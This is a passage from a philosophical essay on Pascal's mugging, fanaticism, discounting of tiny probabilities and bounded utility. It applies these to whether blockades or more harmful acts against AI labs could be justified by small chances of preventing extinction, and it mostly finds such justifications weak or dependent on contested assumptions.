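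Wilkinson's last example replaces Egypt with the Indus Valley civilisation, which lasted from about 3300 to 1300 BCE and about which archaeologists know much less. A donor who rejects fanaticism and has this kind of uncertainty about how good life was there has to rank the long shot above the safe bet. She already knows that if she spent years excavating and learned exactly how good life had been, she would no longer rank the long shot higher, whatever she found. Yet she isn't allowed to adopt that ranking until she has done the excavation. Wilkinson thinks that accepting fanaticism is less absurd than this.

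### The St. Petersburg game

Both arguments appeal to general principles, and Russell shows that these principles, in their general form, also contradict fanaticism. His proofs use the St. Petersburg game, in which someone flips a coin until it lands heads. The game saves 2 lives if that happens on the first flip, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. Each possible length of the game adds one life to the expected value (½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + ...), so the expected value is infinite, although the game can only ever save a finite number of people.

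Beckstead and Thomas set their version of the Egypt argument in a distant galaxy. It assumes that the better of two options here stays better whatever is happening in that galaxy. Russell tests this assumption with two lotteries, A and B, each with the same odds as the St. Petersburg game but saving one life fewer at every stage (1, 3, 7 and so on). The game is clearly better than either lottery, so playing it both here and in the distant galaxy, on the same coin flips, should be better than having A here and B there.

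Now let an extra coin decide how A and B pay out. Write *G* for the number of lives that the game saves.

| | Extra coin lands heads | Extra coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery A, here | 1 | 2*G* − 1 |
| Lottery B, far away | 2*G* − 1 | 1 |
| A and B together | 2*G* | 2*G* |
| The game in both places | 2*G* | 2*G* |

Each lesser lottery has the right odds, saving 1 life half the time, 3 a quarter of the time and 7 an eighth of the time. But together they always save exactly as many people as two copies of the game, so the pair cannot be worse than the two games. If only the number of lives matters, then, distant events sometimes affect which option is better, and fanatics must accept this as much as their opponents do.

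A weaker principle, limited to gambles with finitely many possible outcomes, avoids the contradiction and still supports fanaticism. But Russell doubts that anyone has a reason to believe it other than the idea behind the general principle, and the general principle leads to a contradiction.

The Indus Valley argument is no stronger. It assumes that if you would judge one option no better than another whatever you learned, then it is no better now. Fanatics break this rule too, because they can build a St. Petersburg game from any kind of good. They choose a second prize so large that a 1 in 4 chance of it is better than the first prize for certain, a third so large that a 1 in 8 chance of it is better than the second for certain, and so on. A game that pays these prizes with these chances is better than any prize it can pay. Suppose two such games use separate coins, and one has slightly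 better prizes. Fanatics judge that game better before anyone flips a coin, but whatever prize they learn it has paid, they will judge that prize worse than the other game, which is still unplayed.

Russell thinks it is too early to be confident about whether fanaticism is true. Its opponents can keep some of the sweeping principles, but only if they accept odd conclusions of their own, such as a limit on how much value a galaxy can contain.

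Tarsney is less neutral, because he thinks these games lead a fanatic to choose badly. Suppose she can choose between two games that use the same flips of a blue coin, one of which always pays more than the other. If she chooses the richer game, she may exchange her prize, after seeing it, for a new game on a green coin with poorer prizes than either blue game. She knows she will always make the exchange, because an unplayed game is worth more to her than any prize she could win. She would therefore end up with the green game, so she picks the poorer blue game instead. She is then certain to do worse than if she had taken the richer game and kept her prize. In Tarsney's view, her best defence is that when the possibilities are infinite, even a rational person can't always avoid this kind of loss.

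The objection works only if the prizes have no upper limit. If the largest possible prize is the 10¹⁶ lives in Bostrom's estimate, doubling reaches it after about 53 flips. The game's expected value is then about 53 lives, far less than its best prizes, and the paradox disappears. The St. Petersburg game is therefore an objection to the claim that rational people must keep multiplying probabilities by stakes however large the stakes become, but not to a protester who multiplies a one-in-a-billion chance by 10¹⁶ lives.

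Infinite prizes cause a more practical problem. Beckstead and Thomas show that a fanatic must prefer *any* chance of an infinite good to any certain finite good, because some finite prize at the same odds would be better than the certain good, and an infinite prize is better still. They imagine descendants who could build a utopia but instead spend nearly everything on research into infinite value. These descendants are almost sure that infinite value is impossible, but they continue as long as they are not completely sure.

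This would remove the limit that a finite future places on how much harm the case for disruption can justify. Beckstead and Thomas point out that a fanatic's priorities might not change much, since keeping humanity alive is probably also the best way to achieve any infinite good. But no finite harm would be too great if it made that good more likely.

Some philosophers treat uncertainty about which moral theory is true like any other uncertainty, and weigh each theory by its probability. Beckstead and Thomas prove that on this approach, anyone who gives a fanatical theory even the slightest credence ends up with fanatical preferences. They add that this may be a reason to reject the approach.

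### Tarsney's middle position

If full fanaticism is irrational, the obvious alternative is a rule that some probabilities are too small to justify a serious sacrifice, however large the prize. Tarsney finds that this rule also fails once it covers the choices people really face. As with the stranger's coin in the alley, both of the outcomes a protester faces may be quite likely, but she changes their probabilities only by a tiny amount. A useful rule would therefore have to be that a large enough certain benefit is always better than a small enough change in probability.

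Suppose that the certain benefit is one extra life and that the rule applies to chances of one in a million or less. One ticket will be drawn from a million to decide how many people survive, and every ticket starts with 10 million survivors. The first step adds one survivor to every ticket but removes a million from ticket 1. This counts as an improvement under the rule, because the extra life is certain and ticket 1 has only a one-in-a-million chance of being drawn. The second step adds another survivor to every ticket and removes a million from ticket 2, and so on through all the tickets. After a million steps that each count as an improvement, every ticket has gained a million survivors and lost a million, so the raffle is exactly as it was at the start.

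This circle takes a million steps to complete, and Tarsney grants that few people would ever be led through them all. He still thinks a circular ranking is too serious a flaw to accept. Bounded utility, a measure of value with a ceiling, avoids the circle, but because it does, it must sometimes rank a tiny change in probability above a guaranteed benefit.

A position between the two extremes needs its own support, even if neither extreme can be proved. Tarsney's best support for one is an example in which a black hole will destroy the Earth in fifty years. Humanity can build one of two starships, each of which will work only if a certain theory of physics is true. The theories are equally likely. If the first is true, the universe contains millions of other civilisations; if the second is true, humanity is probably alone. Both ships offer the same chance of saving humanity, but it seems reasonable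 to build the ship that works if the second theory is true, because that makes it much less likely that the universe ends up empty. Someone who makes this choice cares about the chance that things go well enough, as well as the expected number of lives. The example also somewhat weakens Wilkinson's Egyptian objection, since here the existence of civilisations we will never meet does seem relevant to what we should do.

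Tarsney concludes that rationality allows a range of attitudes to long shots and forbids only the extremes, a view he calls permissivism. One person may rank options by expected value for prizes of any size she is likely to meet, without deciding how far beyond that she would follow it. Another may lose interest in long shots much sooner. A third may have no settled preference between a long shot and a safe bet, since on Tarsney's view rational people needn't rank every pair of options. This freedom may be smaller in practice, because he also argues that uncertainty about the rest of the universe brings most reasonable views closer to expected value.

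### What follows for protest

Under permissivism, a critic can't dismiss someone who protests against AI labs as irrational just because she acts on a one-in-a-billion chance, but she can't tell everyone else that logic requires them to agree with her. This matters most when the act would hurt someone. If a researcher may reasonably decline to risk his life for a one-in-a-billion chance of saving 10¹⁶ people, then someone who attacks him for the sake of that chance is forcing her own attitude to risk on him, and no proof of fanaticism entitles her to do that.

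Even if fanaticism is true, it doesn't follow that the prize at stake in AI is large enough to justify the gamble. The thesis is that *some* prize would justify the gamble at any given odds, but it doesn't specify how large that prize must be. In *Summary*, a plain-language account of Wilkinson's paper, Harris applies the argument to campaigns for nuclear disarmament and says it strengthens the case for them provided that their potential impact is large enough.

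Suppose someone scores a rescue by the square root of the number of lives saved, so that saving 100 people counts ten times as much as saving one. She is a fanatic, because square roots grow without limit. For her, a one-in-a-billion chance of saving 10¹⁶ people scores 10⁻⁹ × 10⁸ = 0.1, while saving one person for certain scores 1. She would save the one person unless the one-in-a-billion chance was of saving more than 10¹⁸ people. If she scores deaths in the same way, she could still support a blockade that offered the original 0.1 and had a 1 in 100 chance of causing one death, which scores 0.01. She could not support an act that offered the same benefit but was certain to kill someone. A person who multiplied the probability by the number of lives would value that benefit at 10 million lives and could support both.

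The devil's trades don't close this gap. Each trade multiplies the number of lives saved by ten and cuts the probability of success by 0.1%. Starting from one life saved for certain, 16 trades raise the prize to 10¹⁶ lives and leave the chance of success at 98.4%. Getting down to one in a billion takes about 20,700 trades. If the prize could only reach 10¹⁶ lives by then, the devil could increase it by only about 0.18% per trade. That is still a good trade by expected value, but it is much less attractive than a tenfold increase, and a slightly cautious person could turn it down without seeming timid. The original sequence is persuasive because its prizes soon exceed the number of lives the future could contain, even on Bostrom's estimate of 10⁵².

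Fanaticism also applies only to acts that make the desired outcome more likely, and a protest does so only if it is more likely to prevent extinction than to cause it. The value of preventing extinction is not evidence that a protest meets this condition, so a fanatic needs evidence about how companies, governments and the public respond to disruptive protests.

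## Ignoring small probabilities: thresholds and far-fetched possibilities

Probability discounting is the view that people should, or at least may, treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero when deciding what to do. If one protest's chance of preventing extinction were that small, evidence about how companies respond to protest would hardly matter. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, traces the view to Nicolaus Bernoulli, who introduced the St. Petersburg game and proposed to solve its puzzle by ignoring very improbable cases.

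Modern defenders of ignoring tiny probabilities disagree about whether a rational person should ignore them, as Bradley Monton holds, or is merely permitted to, as Nicholas Smith holds. If Monton is right, someone who blockades a lab for a negligible chance of preventing extinction is making a mistake. Smith's view implies that she can reasonably act on that chance and that a researcher inside the lab can reasonably dismiss it.

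The rule, set out formally in Martin Smith's *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* (2022), has two steps. First, we discard every possible outcome of an act that has a probability below the threshold. Then we scale up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one, and calculate expected value as usual. A threshold of one in a million removes the blockade's one-in-a-billion chance of averting extinction but keeps its 1 in 100 chance of causing a death, so only the harm counts. Raising the number of future lives from 10¹⁶ to 10⁵² doesn't change this result. For the same reason, a mugger can't make an offer more attractive by doubling the prize.

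### Choosing the threshold

The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon put the threshold at 1 in 10,000, his figure for the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, because reasonable people usually ignore that chance. Condorcet preferred 1 in 144,768, the difference between a 47-year-old man's chance of dying within 24 hours and a 37-year-old's, because he thought nobody would worry about a difference that small. Kosonen reports both figures and contrasts them with Monton's suggestion of 1 in 2 quadrillion. Monton thinks people may set their own thresholds, within reason.

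Buffon's threshold is 200 billion times as high as Monton's, and the blockade falls between them. Buffon would ignore a one-in-a-billion chance, but on Monton's figure it counts in full. So does a chance of one in a quadrillion, which is what Balfour's Pascal gave the story about the plague and the brewery, so a follower of Monton might still have to buy the pint. (He could refuse Bostrom's mugger, whose odds were one in 10 quadrillion.)

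Beckstead and Thomas raised a deeper problem that remains wherever the threshold is set. Someone who ignores chances below the threshold but adds up value without limit is still a fanatic about chances above it. With Monton's figure, she would give up any certain good, however large, for a 1 in 2 quadrillion chance of a big enough prize, yet turn down a far bigger prize at very slightly longer odds. Kosonen thinks a vague threshold might help somewhat.

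Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, adds that people who ignore small risks can no longer rank them. Someone who ignores any chance below 1 in a million must treat a 1 in 10 million chance of extinction as no worse than a 1 in 10 billion chance of extinction, and no worse than a 1 in 10 million chance of a single death.

*Thresholds for Pascal's mugging* describes how to derive a threshold from uncertainty about everything an act does *not* affect. If someone is very unsure how much good there is in the rest of the world, that uncertainty can swamp a long shot's tiny chance of a huge benefit. The long shot then no longer stochastically dominates the safe bet, and she is free to ignore it. But the threshold depends on the shape of her uncertainty about the rest of the world, which is hardly easier to estimate than a blockade's chance of success.

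### One in a million

Regulators have used thresholds for decades. De minimis risk management, named after the legal maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles, separates the possible harms of a policy that need a full analysis from those that officials may dismiss. As a guideline, Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a risk of death below one in a million per year as broadly acceptable. The US Food and Drug Administration allows residues of cancer-causing veterinary drugs in meat if they correspond to a lifetime cancer risk of no more than one in a million. Other approaches base the threshold on the risks people already run in daily life. Martin Smith reports the complaint that those risks vary with time and place, and that people don't always ignore them.

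These figures don't apply to extinction. An official who dismisses a one-in-a-million risk of one death ignores an expected loss of a millionth of a life, and investigating the risk would probably cost more than preventing that loss is worth. Someone who dismisses a one-in-a-billion chance of saving 8 billion people ignores an expected benefit of eight lives, which is 8 million times as much. Expected value alone can justify the official's practice, but the protester's critic needs another reason to ignore a benefit that expected value theory treats as large.

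Even for ordinary harms, the threshold is safe only when few people bear the risk. Kosonen imagines someone firing a gun into the air at a crowded celebration. Everyone enjoys a few seconds of excitement, and each person's chance of being hit is negligible, but the bullet will probably hit somebody. Similarly, suppose a blockade's 1 in 100 chance of causing a death comes from delaying an ambulance that any of 100,000 residents might need. Each resident's risk is 1 in 10 million, so a protester who applied the threshold person by person could ignore all of these risks.

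A rule of ignoring small probabilities must also apply to everyone. If a protester should ignore a 1 in 10 million chance of preventing extinction, an AI company should ignore a 1 in 10 million chance that its next model will cause extinction, even though that is an expected 800 deaths among people now alive. Somebody planning an attack could likewise ignore a 1 in 10 million chance that it would end in catastrophe, and few critics of the activists would accept either conclusion.

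People often take precautions against risks of about one in a million. A jet engine fails roughly once in 400,000 flight hours, and fewer than one flight in a million ends in a fatal crash because of an engine failure. Pilots still rehearse engine failures in simulators and plan for one before every take-off, and nobody considers this a Pascal's mugging. But this is weaker evidence than it looks for acting on a one-off chance that small, since airlines make millions of flights a year and a one-in-a-million risk on each would soon produce a crash.

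Asteroids are a better example, because there is only one Earth. An asteroid more than 10 kilometres wide hits it about once every 150 million years, so the chance in any century is about 1 in 1.5 million. Most people are glad that astronomers keep watch, but a government that ignored chances below one in a million would tell them to stop. The same threshold would rule out voting to change the result of a US presidential election, since even in the closest states the chance that one vote would decide the 2008 election was about 1 in 10 million.

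So a threshold of one in a million is too high to match what people actually do, but it's still unclear how to treat a guess of one in a billion. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* distinguishes objective chances from credences that reflect uncertainty about how the world works. A ticket in a fair lottery with a billion tickets has a known chance of winning, and rounding it down to zero throws away information. But nobody has evidence precise enough to tell whether a blockade's chance of preventing extinction is one in a billion or one in a trillion. Rethink Priorities argues that this is sometimes a good reason to round such a number down to zero.

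That seems a fair reply to a protester who has made up her probability. But zero is also a guess, and with 10¹⁶ lives at stake, replacing one in a billion with zero removes 10 million expected lives from the calculation. Coarse evidence is a better reason to distrust the whole calculation than to assume the benefit is zero.

### Splitting outcomes and going in circles

Even with an agreed threshold, whether an outcome falls below it depends on how finely someone describes it. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, imagines a game that picks a whole number at random between −1 and some enormous number and pays that many dollars. The worst result is losing a dollar and nearly all the others are gains, so the game is clearly worth playing. Yet every result is improbable enough to ignore, and ignoring them all leaves no outcomes from which to calculate the game's value.

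Martin Smith imagines a homeowner who wants to drill into a wall to hang a painting. One in 10,000 similar houses has asbestos in the walls. Half of those have blue asbestos and half have brown, which is equally dangerous. If the homeowner ignores risks below 1 in 15,000, the risk of releasing asbestos still counts. But the risks of releasing blue and brown asbestos are each only 1 in 20,000, so a homeowner who lists them separately may ignore both and drill. Someone could ignore a 10% risk of extinction in the same way by dividing it among a million different dates and methods. The philosopher Yoaav Isaacs objected that people who ignore small probabilities will accept arbitrarily high risks for arbitrarily little reward, as Kaczmarek notes in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*.

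An obvious fix is to treat equally good or bad outcomes as one outcome, so that blue and brown asbestos count together. This works less well for AI, because catastrophes that unfold differently will usually differ at least slightly in value and so still count separately. Kosonen points out that a person could then ignore even a high probability of making a difference, if it were split among enough outcomes that each had a small probability.

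She finds a version called tail discounting more plausible. It ranks an act's outcomes from worst to best and ignores only a thin slice of probability at each end, so dividing the middle outcomes more finely doesn't matter. But tail discounting doesn't defeat the case for the blockade. The blockade moves a billionth of the total probability from extinction to survival. If both outcomes are fairly likely, neither fits entirely within the ignored slices, so the difference in value between them still counts in the expected value calculation.

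Tail discounting can remove the most extravagant futures, such as those with space settlement or minds that run on computers, if they are unlikely enough. Kosonen calculates that about 12 trillion future people would be left. This assumes that the population stays at 11 billion, that everyone lives to 80, and that humanity lasts another 87,000 years, which is the least it can expect if only natural causes of extinction are counted. A one-in-a-billion chance of averting extinction is then worth 12,000 lives rather than 10 million, which is still more than enough to justify the act that kills a thousand people.

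A discounter can dismiss the blockade only by ignoring the chance that her own act changes whether humanity survives. Kosonen calls this kind of rule state discounting and gives an example of how it can go wrong. A donor is choosing between a malaria charity and two AI safety projects. The risk of an AI catastrophe is 5%, and the threshold is 2%, an implausible figure chosen to keep the numbers readable.

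| Donation | Lives saved now | Remaining risk of AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Malaria charity | 2 | 5% |
| Mixed AI safety project | 1 | 4% |
| Pure AI safety project | 0 | 3% |

Comparing two options at a time, the donor prefers the pure project to the malaria charity, because a difference of two percentage points is just large enough to count. She prefers the malaria charity to the mixed project, because she ignores a difference of one point and the charity saves an extra life. For the same reason, she prefers the mixed project to the pure one, so her preferences form a circle. This circle has three steps, whereas the one in Tarsney's raffle had a million. Comparing all three donations at once breaks the circle, but she then chooses the malaria charity, even though she would choose the pure project if the mixed one weren't available.

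Discounters can also lose out because small probabilities can grow as events unfold, a problem Kosonen thinks may be among the hardest for the view. Suppose an organiser has a plan with a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting extinction. Her threshold is one in a million, so she prefers this plan to one that would save one life for certain. But neither plan can go ahead without a permit, which she has only a 1 in 100 chance of getting. For now, her first plan has a 1 in 10 million chance of averting extinction, so she ignores that chance and pays a small fee to switch to the second. If the permit arrives, the chance is 1 in 100,000 again and she pays to switch back. If it doesn't, she has paid the fee for nothing. Either way, she ends up worse off than if she had never switched.

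Monton and Nicholas Smith reply that a rational person can commit herself in advance and should judge similar choices together. In *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, Cibinel (2023) doubts that any precise version of the rule can succeed. Some lotteries have only improbable outcomes, none of which anyone should ignore, so anyone who follows the rule needs a procedure for deciding which outcomes to drop. Cibinel argues that every such procedure leads either to circular preferences or to verdicts as fanatical as those the rule was meant to avoid, and that letting the threshold vary with the context doesn't help.

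### Ten thousand blockades

Anyone who judges similar choices together has to decide which ones to group. A threshold of one in a million rules out a single blockade with a one-in-a-billion chance of averting extinction. But if activists hold 10,000 such blockades and their chances are independent, the combined chance is about 1 in 100,000, which is above the threshold. Counting only people now alive, the campaign saves 80,000 lives in expectation and loses 100. Under this rule, the campaign is therefore justified even though no single blockade in it is.

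| What the threshold applies to | Chance of averting extinction | With a threshold of 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| One of 50 people at a blockade (equal share) | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | ignored |
| One blockade | 10⁻⁹ | ignored |
| 100 blockades by the same group | 10⁻⁷ | ignored |
| A movement's 10,000 blockades | 10⁻⁵ | counted |

Kosonen illustrates the same conflict with the example of an asteroid that is about to hit the Earth. Many defence systems could each fire at it, at a small cost and with a tiny chance of success. If they all fire, one will probably hit. If every operator ignores her own tiny chance, none fires and everyone dies.

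A commenter in the 2026 LessWrong discussion about the stranger's coin made a similar reply. Suppose that handing over any one of a vast number of wallets would give a tiny chance of sending everyone to heaven, and that handing over all of them would make a large difference. If people refuse each trade because they worry about Pascal's mugging, they refuse them all, and everyone goes to hell. The commenter thought that a worry with this result must be mistaken, at least where the many small actions are really available.

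The reply is right about the asteroid, but it depends on the chances adding up. As Kosonen notes, if countless people all pay Bostrom's mugger, their combined chance of a reward is still tiny, because either he has magic powers or he doesn't. Blockades may be more like the mugger than the defence systems. If they all depend on whether AI companies ever give in to this kind of pressure, they will mostly succeed or fail together, and 10,000 of them may have little more chance of success than one. Multiplying one blockade's chance by 10,000 assumes that each blockade's outcome is independent of the others.

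Where the chances do add up, Kosonen thinks people should ask whether they and others *together* have a non-negligible chance of making a difference. She admits this is hard to make precise. It isn't clear whether the others must act or only face the same choice, or how similar their choices must be. If the others must act, a lone protester can't count the chances of 9,999 other blockades that nobody is planning. Evidential decision theory, which tells people to treat their own choice as evidence about what similar people will choose, gives a partial answer. If a protester's decision to turn up is good evidence that thousands like her will do the same, she may count their chances along with her own.

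Zhao's *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* gives a more general reason to evaluate choices as a series. Almost everyone, except the most risk-averse, would prefer a long series of decisions in which people always chose the highest expected value. But a series doesn't always make success likely. In Kosonen's story, Satan offers humanity a coin toss every fifty years. Heads brings an enormous number of happy planets, and tails brings fifty years of agony for everyone on Earth. Someone who maximises expected value accepts all 20 million offers, although the chance that the coin ever lands heads is one in a googolplex. Humanity would almost certainly suffer for most of a billion years and never get the happy planets.

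Grouping acts together could also help someone defend violence. An arsonist could say that he belongs to the same movement as people who blockade doorways, and that their blockades raised the movement's chance of preventing extinction above the threshold, so his own small chance should not be ignored. The calculation would then multiply that chance by the full value at stake.

Kosonen concludes that discounting small probabilities fails as an objection to work on the far future, a case she also makes in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* (2023). On the conservative estimates she uses, spending $1 billion on AI safety would cut the risk of catastrophe by at least 1 in 100,000, and a $10,000 donation would cut it by 1 in 10 billion. The donation counts if people should consider what they can do together, and if they shouldn't, discounting is a bad rule anyway because it leads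 to the asteroid disaster.

Her argument also refutes critics who dismiss a blockade only because its chance of success is one in a billion. It helps protesters much less, because they still have to show that the blockades' small chances combine into a larger one.

### Far-fetched instead of improbable

Something other than the size of the number may put people off the mugger. Kaczmarek compares two cases. In *Mugger*, a shifty man asks for your pocket change and promises to cast a spell that will prevent a quadrillion deaths in another dimension. In *Moonshot*, a warlord is withholding medicine that would save millions of children. In exchange for your pocket change, she promises to release it if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days. Kaczmarek stipulates that the two offers have the same expected value. He would back away from the man but pay the warlord, and he thinks many people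 would do the same.

A probability threshold can't explain this if both chances are equally small. Kaczmarek's explanation is that snow in Los Angeles fits our understanding of the world, while a spell would force us to abandon it. Ten heads in a row is also improbable, but seeing it wouldn't force us to revise the laws of nature.

Kaczmarek holds that people may ignore outlandish possibilities, though he leans against saying that they must. He counts a possibility as outlandish only if it occurs solely under theories that a person scarcely believes, even taken together. He rejects a simpler rule, which would let people ignore any possibility far enough from their best picture of the world, because people can be torn between two pictures. Suppose a device will destroy the world if string theory is true and do nothing if a rival theory is true. Destruction is far-fetched to someone convinced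 of the rival theory, but someone who thinks the two theories are equally likely should not switch the device on.

This defeats the mugger's best tactic, which is to keep raising the prize. He can start with an ordinary story, but as the prize grows, he must eventually promise more than any person could deliver. The offer is then outlandish, and his listener can reject it.

Martin Smith reaches a related view by asking how abnormal an outcome would be, meaning how much explanation it would need. Most people would drive to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend, even though they might kill someone on the way. But they would not get the painkillers by entering an innocent person in a lottery where one ticket means death, even if the lottery had so many tickets that it was safer than the drive. A fatal crash would need a special explanation, such as failed brakes, but the deadly ticket could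 be drawn as easily as any other. Smith therefore uses abnormality to decide which outcomes a person may ignore, and probability only to weigh the rest.

Martin Smith's account handles the asbestos case better than a probability threshold does. Finding asbestos of any kind is exactly as abnormal as finding the least abnormal kind, so dividing a risk that counts always leaves at least one part that counts. The account does worse when many unlikely failures add up. In his example, 20 supports hold up a damaged roof, which will fall if any of them fails. If each has a 1 in 50 chance of failing, the roof has about a 1 in 3 chance of falling. But each failure would be abnormal, so the collapse would be abnormal too, and someone thinking of moving in could apparently ignore the risk. Smith leaves this problem open.

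The two accounts may also differ on *Moonshot*. On Kaczmarek's reading, Martin Smith would allow people to ignore the chance of saving the children, presumably because snow in Los Angeles would need an explanation.

### Is rescue by protest far-fetched?

AI could cause extinction without any magic if companies built systems more capable than people and then lost control of them. Someone who gives that a 10% chance cannot call it outlandish in Kaczmarek's sense. A sceptic can still ignore it if she thinks it is possible only under theories she barely believes. She needn't accept a figure of 1% merely because someone suggests it to be safe. Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* criticises that move in a related debate about whether humanity is passing through a brief period of unusual danger, objecting to giving a strong and implausible claim a nontrivial probability without significant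 new evidence.

Martin Smith's test is harder to apply. Yudkowsky thinks that nobody can tell what such a system will do, so for him a loss of control would need no special explanation. People who trust the companies' safeguards think that a catastrophe could happen only if something went badly wrong. But if safety depends on many safeguards all working, their position is like that of the tenant under the damaged roof. Each failure would be surprising, but extinction could still be fairly likely. A test that lets a company ignore that risk because the failures would be surprising is too lenient.

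Preventing extinction by protest also looks more like snow than a spell. A blockade makes the news, a legislator takes up the cause, and a law delays a dangerous project. Each step is familiar, so under Kaczmarek's test no one may ignore the chance, however small. Under Martin Smith's test, the answer depends on the state of the campaign. If nothing else is pushing the companies to stop, a single blockade saving humanity would need a remarkable explanation, so a protester may ignore the possibility. If a campaign is already close to winning, any further blockade might be the decisive one, much as any ticket might win a lottery, so the protester may not ignore it.

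The same is true of much worse acts. Sabotage or assassination could delay a dangerous project for long enough without breaking any laws of nature. This is improbable but not outlandish, so Kaczmarek's rule would keep the possibility in the calculation.

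## Putting a ceiling on value: bounded utility

Someone who keeps such possibilities in the calculation can still limit how much they count by capping the utility an outcome can have, without changing its probability. This approach is called bounded utility. Kosonen notes in *Tiny probabilities of great value* that the standard axioms of expected utility theory typically require utility to have an upper and a lower limit.

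Under expected utility theory, a person gives each outcome a score, called its utility, and ranks options by their expected score. The score has to rise with the number of lives saved, but it need not rise in proportion. Tarsney (2018) points out in *Exceeding Expectations* that someone can satisfy the theory's axioms and still prefer a 51% chance of saving 10 people to a 50% chance of saving 1,000.

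The economist Robert Aumann thought utility needed a ceiling just to avoid absurd gambles. Without one, he argued, some prize must be so good that a person would give up a long, happy and useful life for a gamble with a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of winning it and death otherwise. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, cites this as an argument for bounded utility that doesn't depend on the St. Petersburg game.

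### The blockade with a ceiling

A simple function with a ceiling is

**u(N) = 1 − exp(−N/10¹⁰)**

where *N* is the number of lives by which the act changes the outcome. The first life saved scores about one ten-billionth, and so does each of the next few million. The score then rises more and more slowly towards 1, which it never reaches. No rescue, however large, can therefore be worth more than 10 billion times as much as saving one person, so this ceiling is worth 10 billion lives.

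Saving the 8 billion people now alive scores about 0.55, and saving 10¹⁶ lives scores almost exactly 1. Counting future people therefore multiplies the stakes by about 1.8, rather than by more than a million as it did without the bound.

Dividing an expected score by the score for one life converts it back into lives. A one-in-a-billion chance of saving 10¹⁶ lives has an expected score of 10⁻⁹, which is worth 10 lives.

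| Chance of averting | Lives at stake | Expected lives, no ceiling | Expected lives, with ceiling | Blockade (costs 0.01) | Far more harmful act (costs 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 8 billion | 8 | 5.5 | justified | not justified |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10¹⁶ | 10 million | 10 | justified | not justified |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 8 billion | 0.000008 | 0.0000055 | not justified | not justified |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 10¹⁶ | 10 | 0.00001 | not justified | not justified |

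Both verdicts that depended on future people have changed. A one-in-a-billion chance no longer justifies the act that kills a thousand people, and a one-in-a-million-billion chance no longer justifies the blockade. Replacing 10¹⁶ with Bostrom's 10⁵² would not visibly change any figure in the ceiling column.

The ceiling also removes most of the temptation to use harsher methods on a hunch. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake and no ceiling, the harmful act could rank above the blockade if it were 0.01 per cent more likely to succeed, but with the ceiling it would have to be about 101 times as likely.

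Bostrom's mugger also fails. If Pascal counts 20,000 happy days as one life and uses the function above, a promise with a one in 10 quadrillion chance of being kept can't be worth more than about half an hour of happiness to him in expectation. He keeps his wallet because it is worth a whole day of happiness to him.

The ceiling is less effective against the stranger in the pub. Even at a probability of one in a quadrillion and with the ceiling in place, buying him a £2 pint has an expected value of nearly five hours of somebody's life. The ceiling limits how much a mugger can gain by promising more, but granting a cheap request can still be reasonable.

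### How high should it be?

The theory doesn't fix the ceiling at 10 billion lives, and Kosonen warns that a very high ceiling can still produce verdicts that seem fanatical. In the running example, if the ceiling is about a trillion lives, a one-in-a-billion chance of saving 10¹⁶ people is worth about 1,000 lives, so any higher ceiling justifies the act that kills a thousand people.

A critic who also wants to rule out the blockade at the same odds must set the ceiling below 10 million lives. But then saving 100 million people for certain scores higher than a 99.99% chance of saving all 8 billion, and few people would accept that ranking just to rule out a blockade.

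The range in between is wide, and people who disagree about protest will be tempted to choose the ceiling that gives the answer they already wanted. A defender of bounded utility can point out that expected value theory also makes a choice by setting no ceiling, but that doesn't help anyone choose between a ceiling of a billion lives and one of a trillion.

### A world already near the ceiling

So far the function has applied only to the difference an act makes, which has an odd result. One person who saves 20 billion lives scores 0.86, but if two people save 10 billion each, they score 0.63 each, or 1.26 together. The same rescue is worth almost half as much again when it is split between two people. Tarsney holds that what ultimately matters is how well things turn out, rather than the difference anyone makes to them.

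The alternative is to apply the function to the total value of the world, which brings back Wilkinson's problem with ancient Egypt. If we count each of the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived as one good life, they would already bring the world to within about 1/22,000 of the ceiling.

For protest, the more serious problem is the effect on ordinary harms. Take the act that kills a thousand people and has a one-in-a-billion chance of averting extinction:

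1. If humanity survives and 10¹⁶ people live, the world ends up so close to the ceiling that the thousand deaths change its score by practically nothing.
2. If humanity dies out soon, the deaths still count. Call the score lost with each of them one unit.
3. Averting extinction lifts the world from the second case almost to the ceiling, which is worth 10 billion units. A one-in-a-billion chance of doing so is worth 10 units.
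4. The expected cost is 1,000 units multiplied by the probability that humanity dies out anyway.

The deaths count as a loss of 100 units at a baseline risk of 10%, so the act is not justified, but at 0.5% they count as a loss of only 5 units, and the act is justified. The baseline risk, which dropped out of the original formula, now matters, and its effect is perverse. If the chance of averting extinction stays the same, killing people to reduce the risk becomes easier to justify the safer humanity already is.

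According to Tarsney, someone with bounded utility who thinks extinction is unlikely, and that survival would very probably lead to an excellent future, will tend to prefer even a tiny cut in extinction risk to the certainty of saving a life. The life saved would most likely add very little utility, because the world would already be near the ceiling. The cut in risk matters only in futures that are still far from the ceiling.

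One way to stop tiny cuts in risk from always taking priority is to set a maximum value beyond which improvements count for nothing. In Tarsney's illustration, any outcome at least as good as a trillion people living long, happy lives gets the maximum score. A benefit large enough to bring every possible outcome up to that maximum can then never rank below a small chance of something better. But in a world safely past the trillion, a thousand deaths would also count for nothing. Tarsney doesn't find the view at all plausible, and for judging harmful protest it is worse than the problem it solves.

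### Very bad outcomes

The function also needs a floor, because it flattens out for gains but falls faster and faster for losses. Causing the deaths of everyone now alive scores about −1.2, more than twice as far from zero as saving them. Causing the loss of 10¹⁶ lives scores a negative number more than 434,000 digits long.

If utility had a ceiling but no floor, the mugger could go back to making threats. Such a utility function would rule out any blockade with even a one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of causing extinction. It would also rule out any AI product that carried the same risk, as well as the drive past the embassy in Balfour's dialogue.

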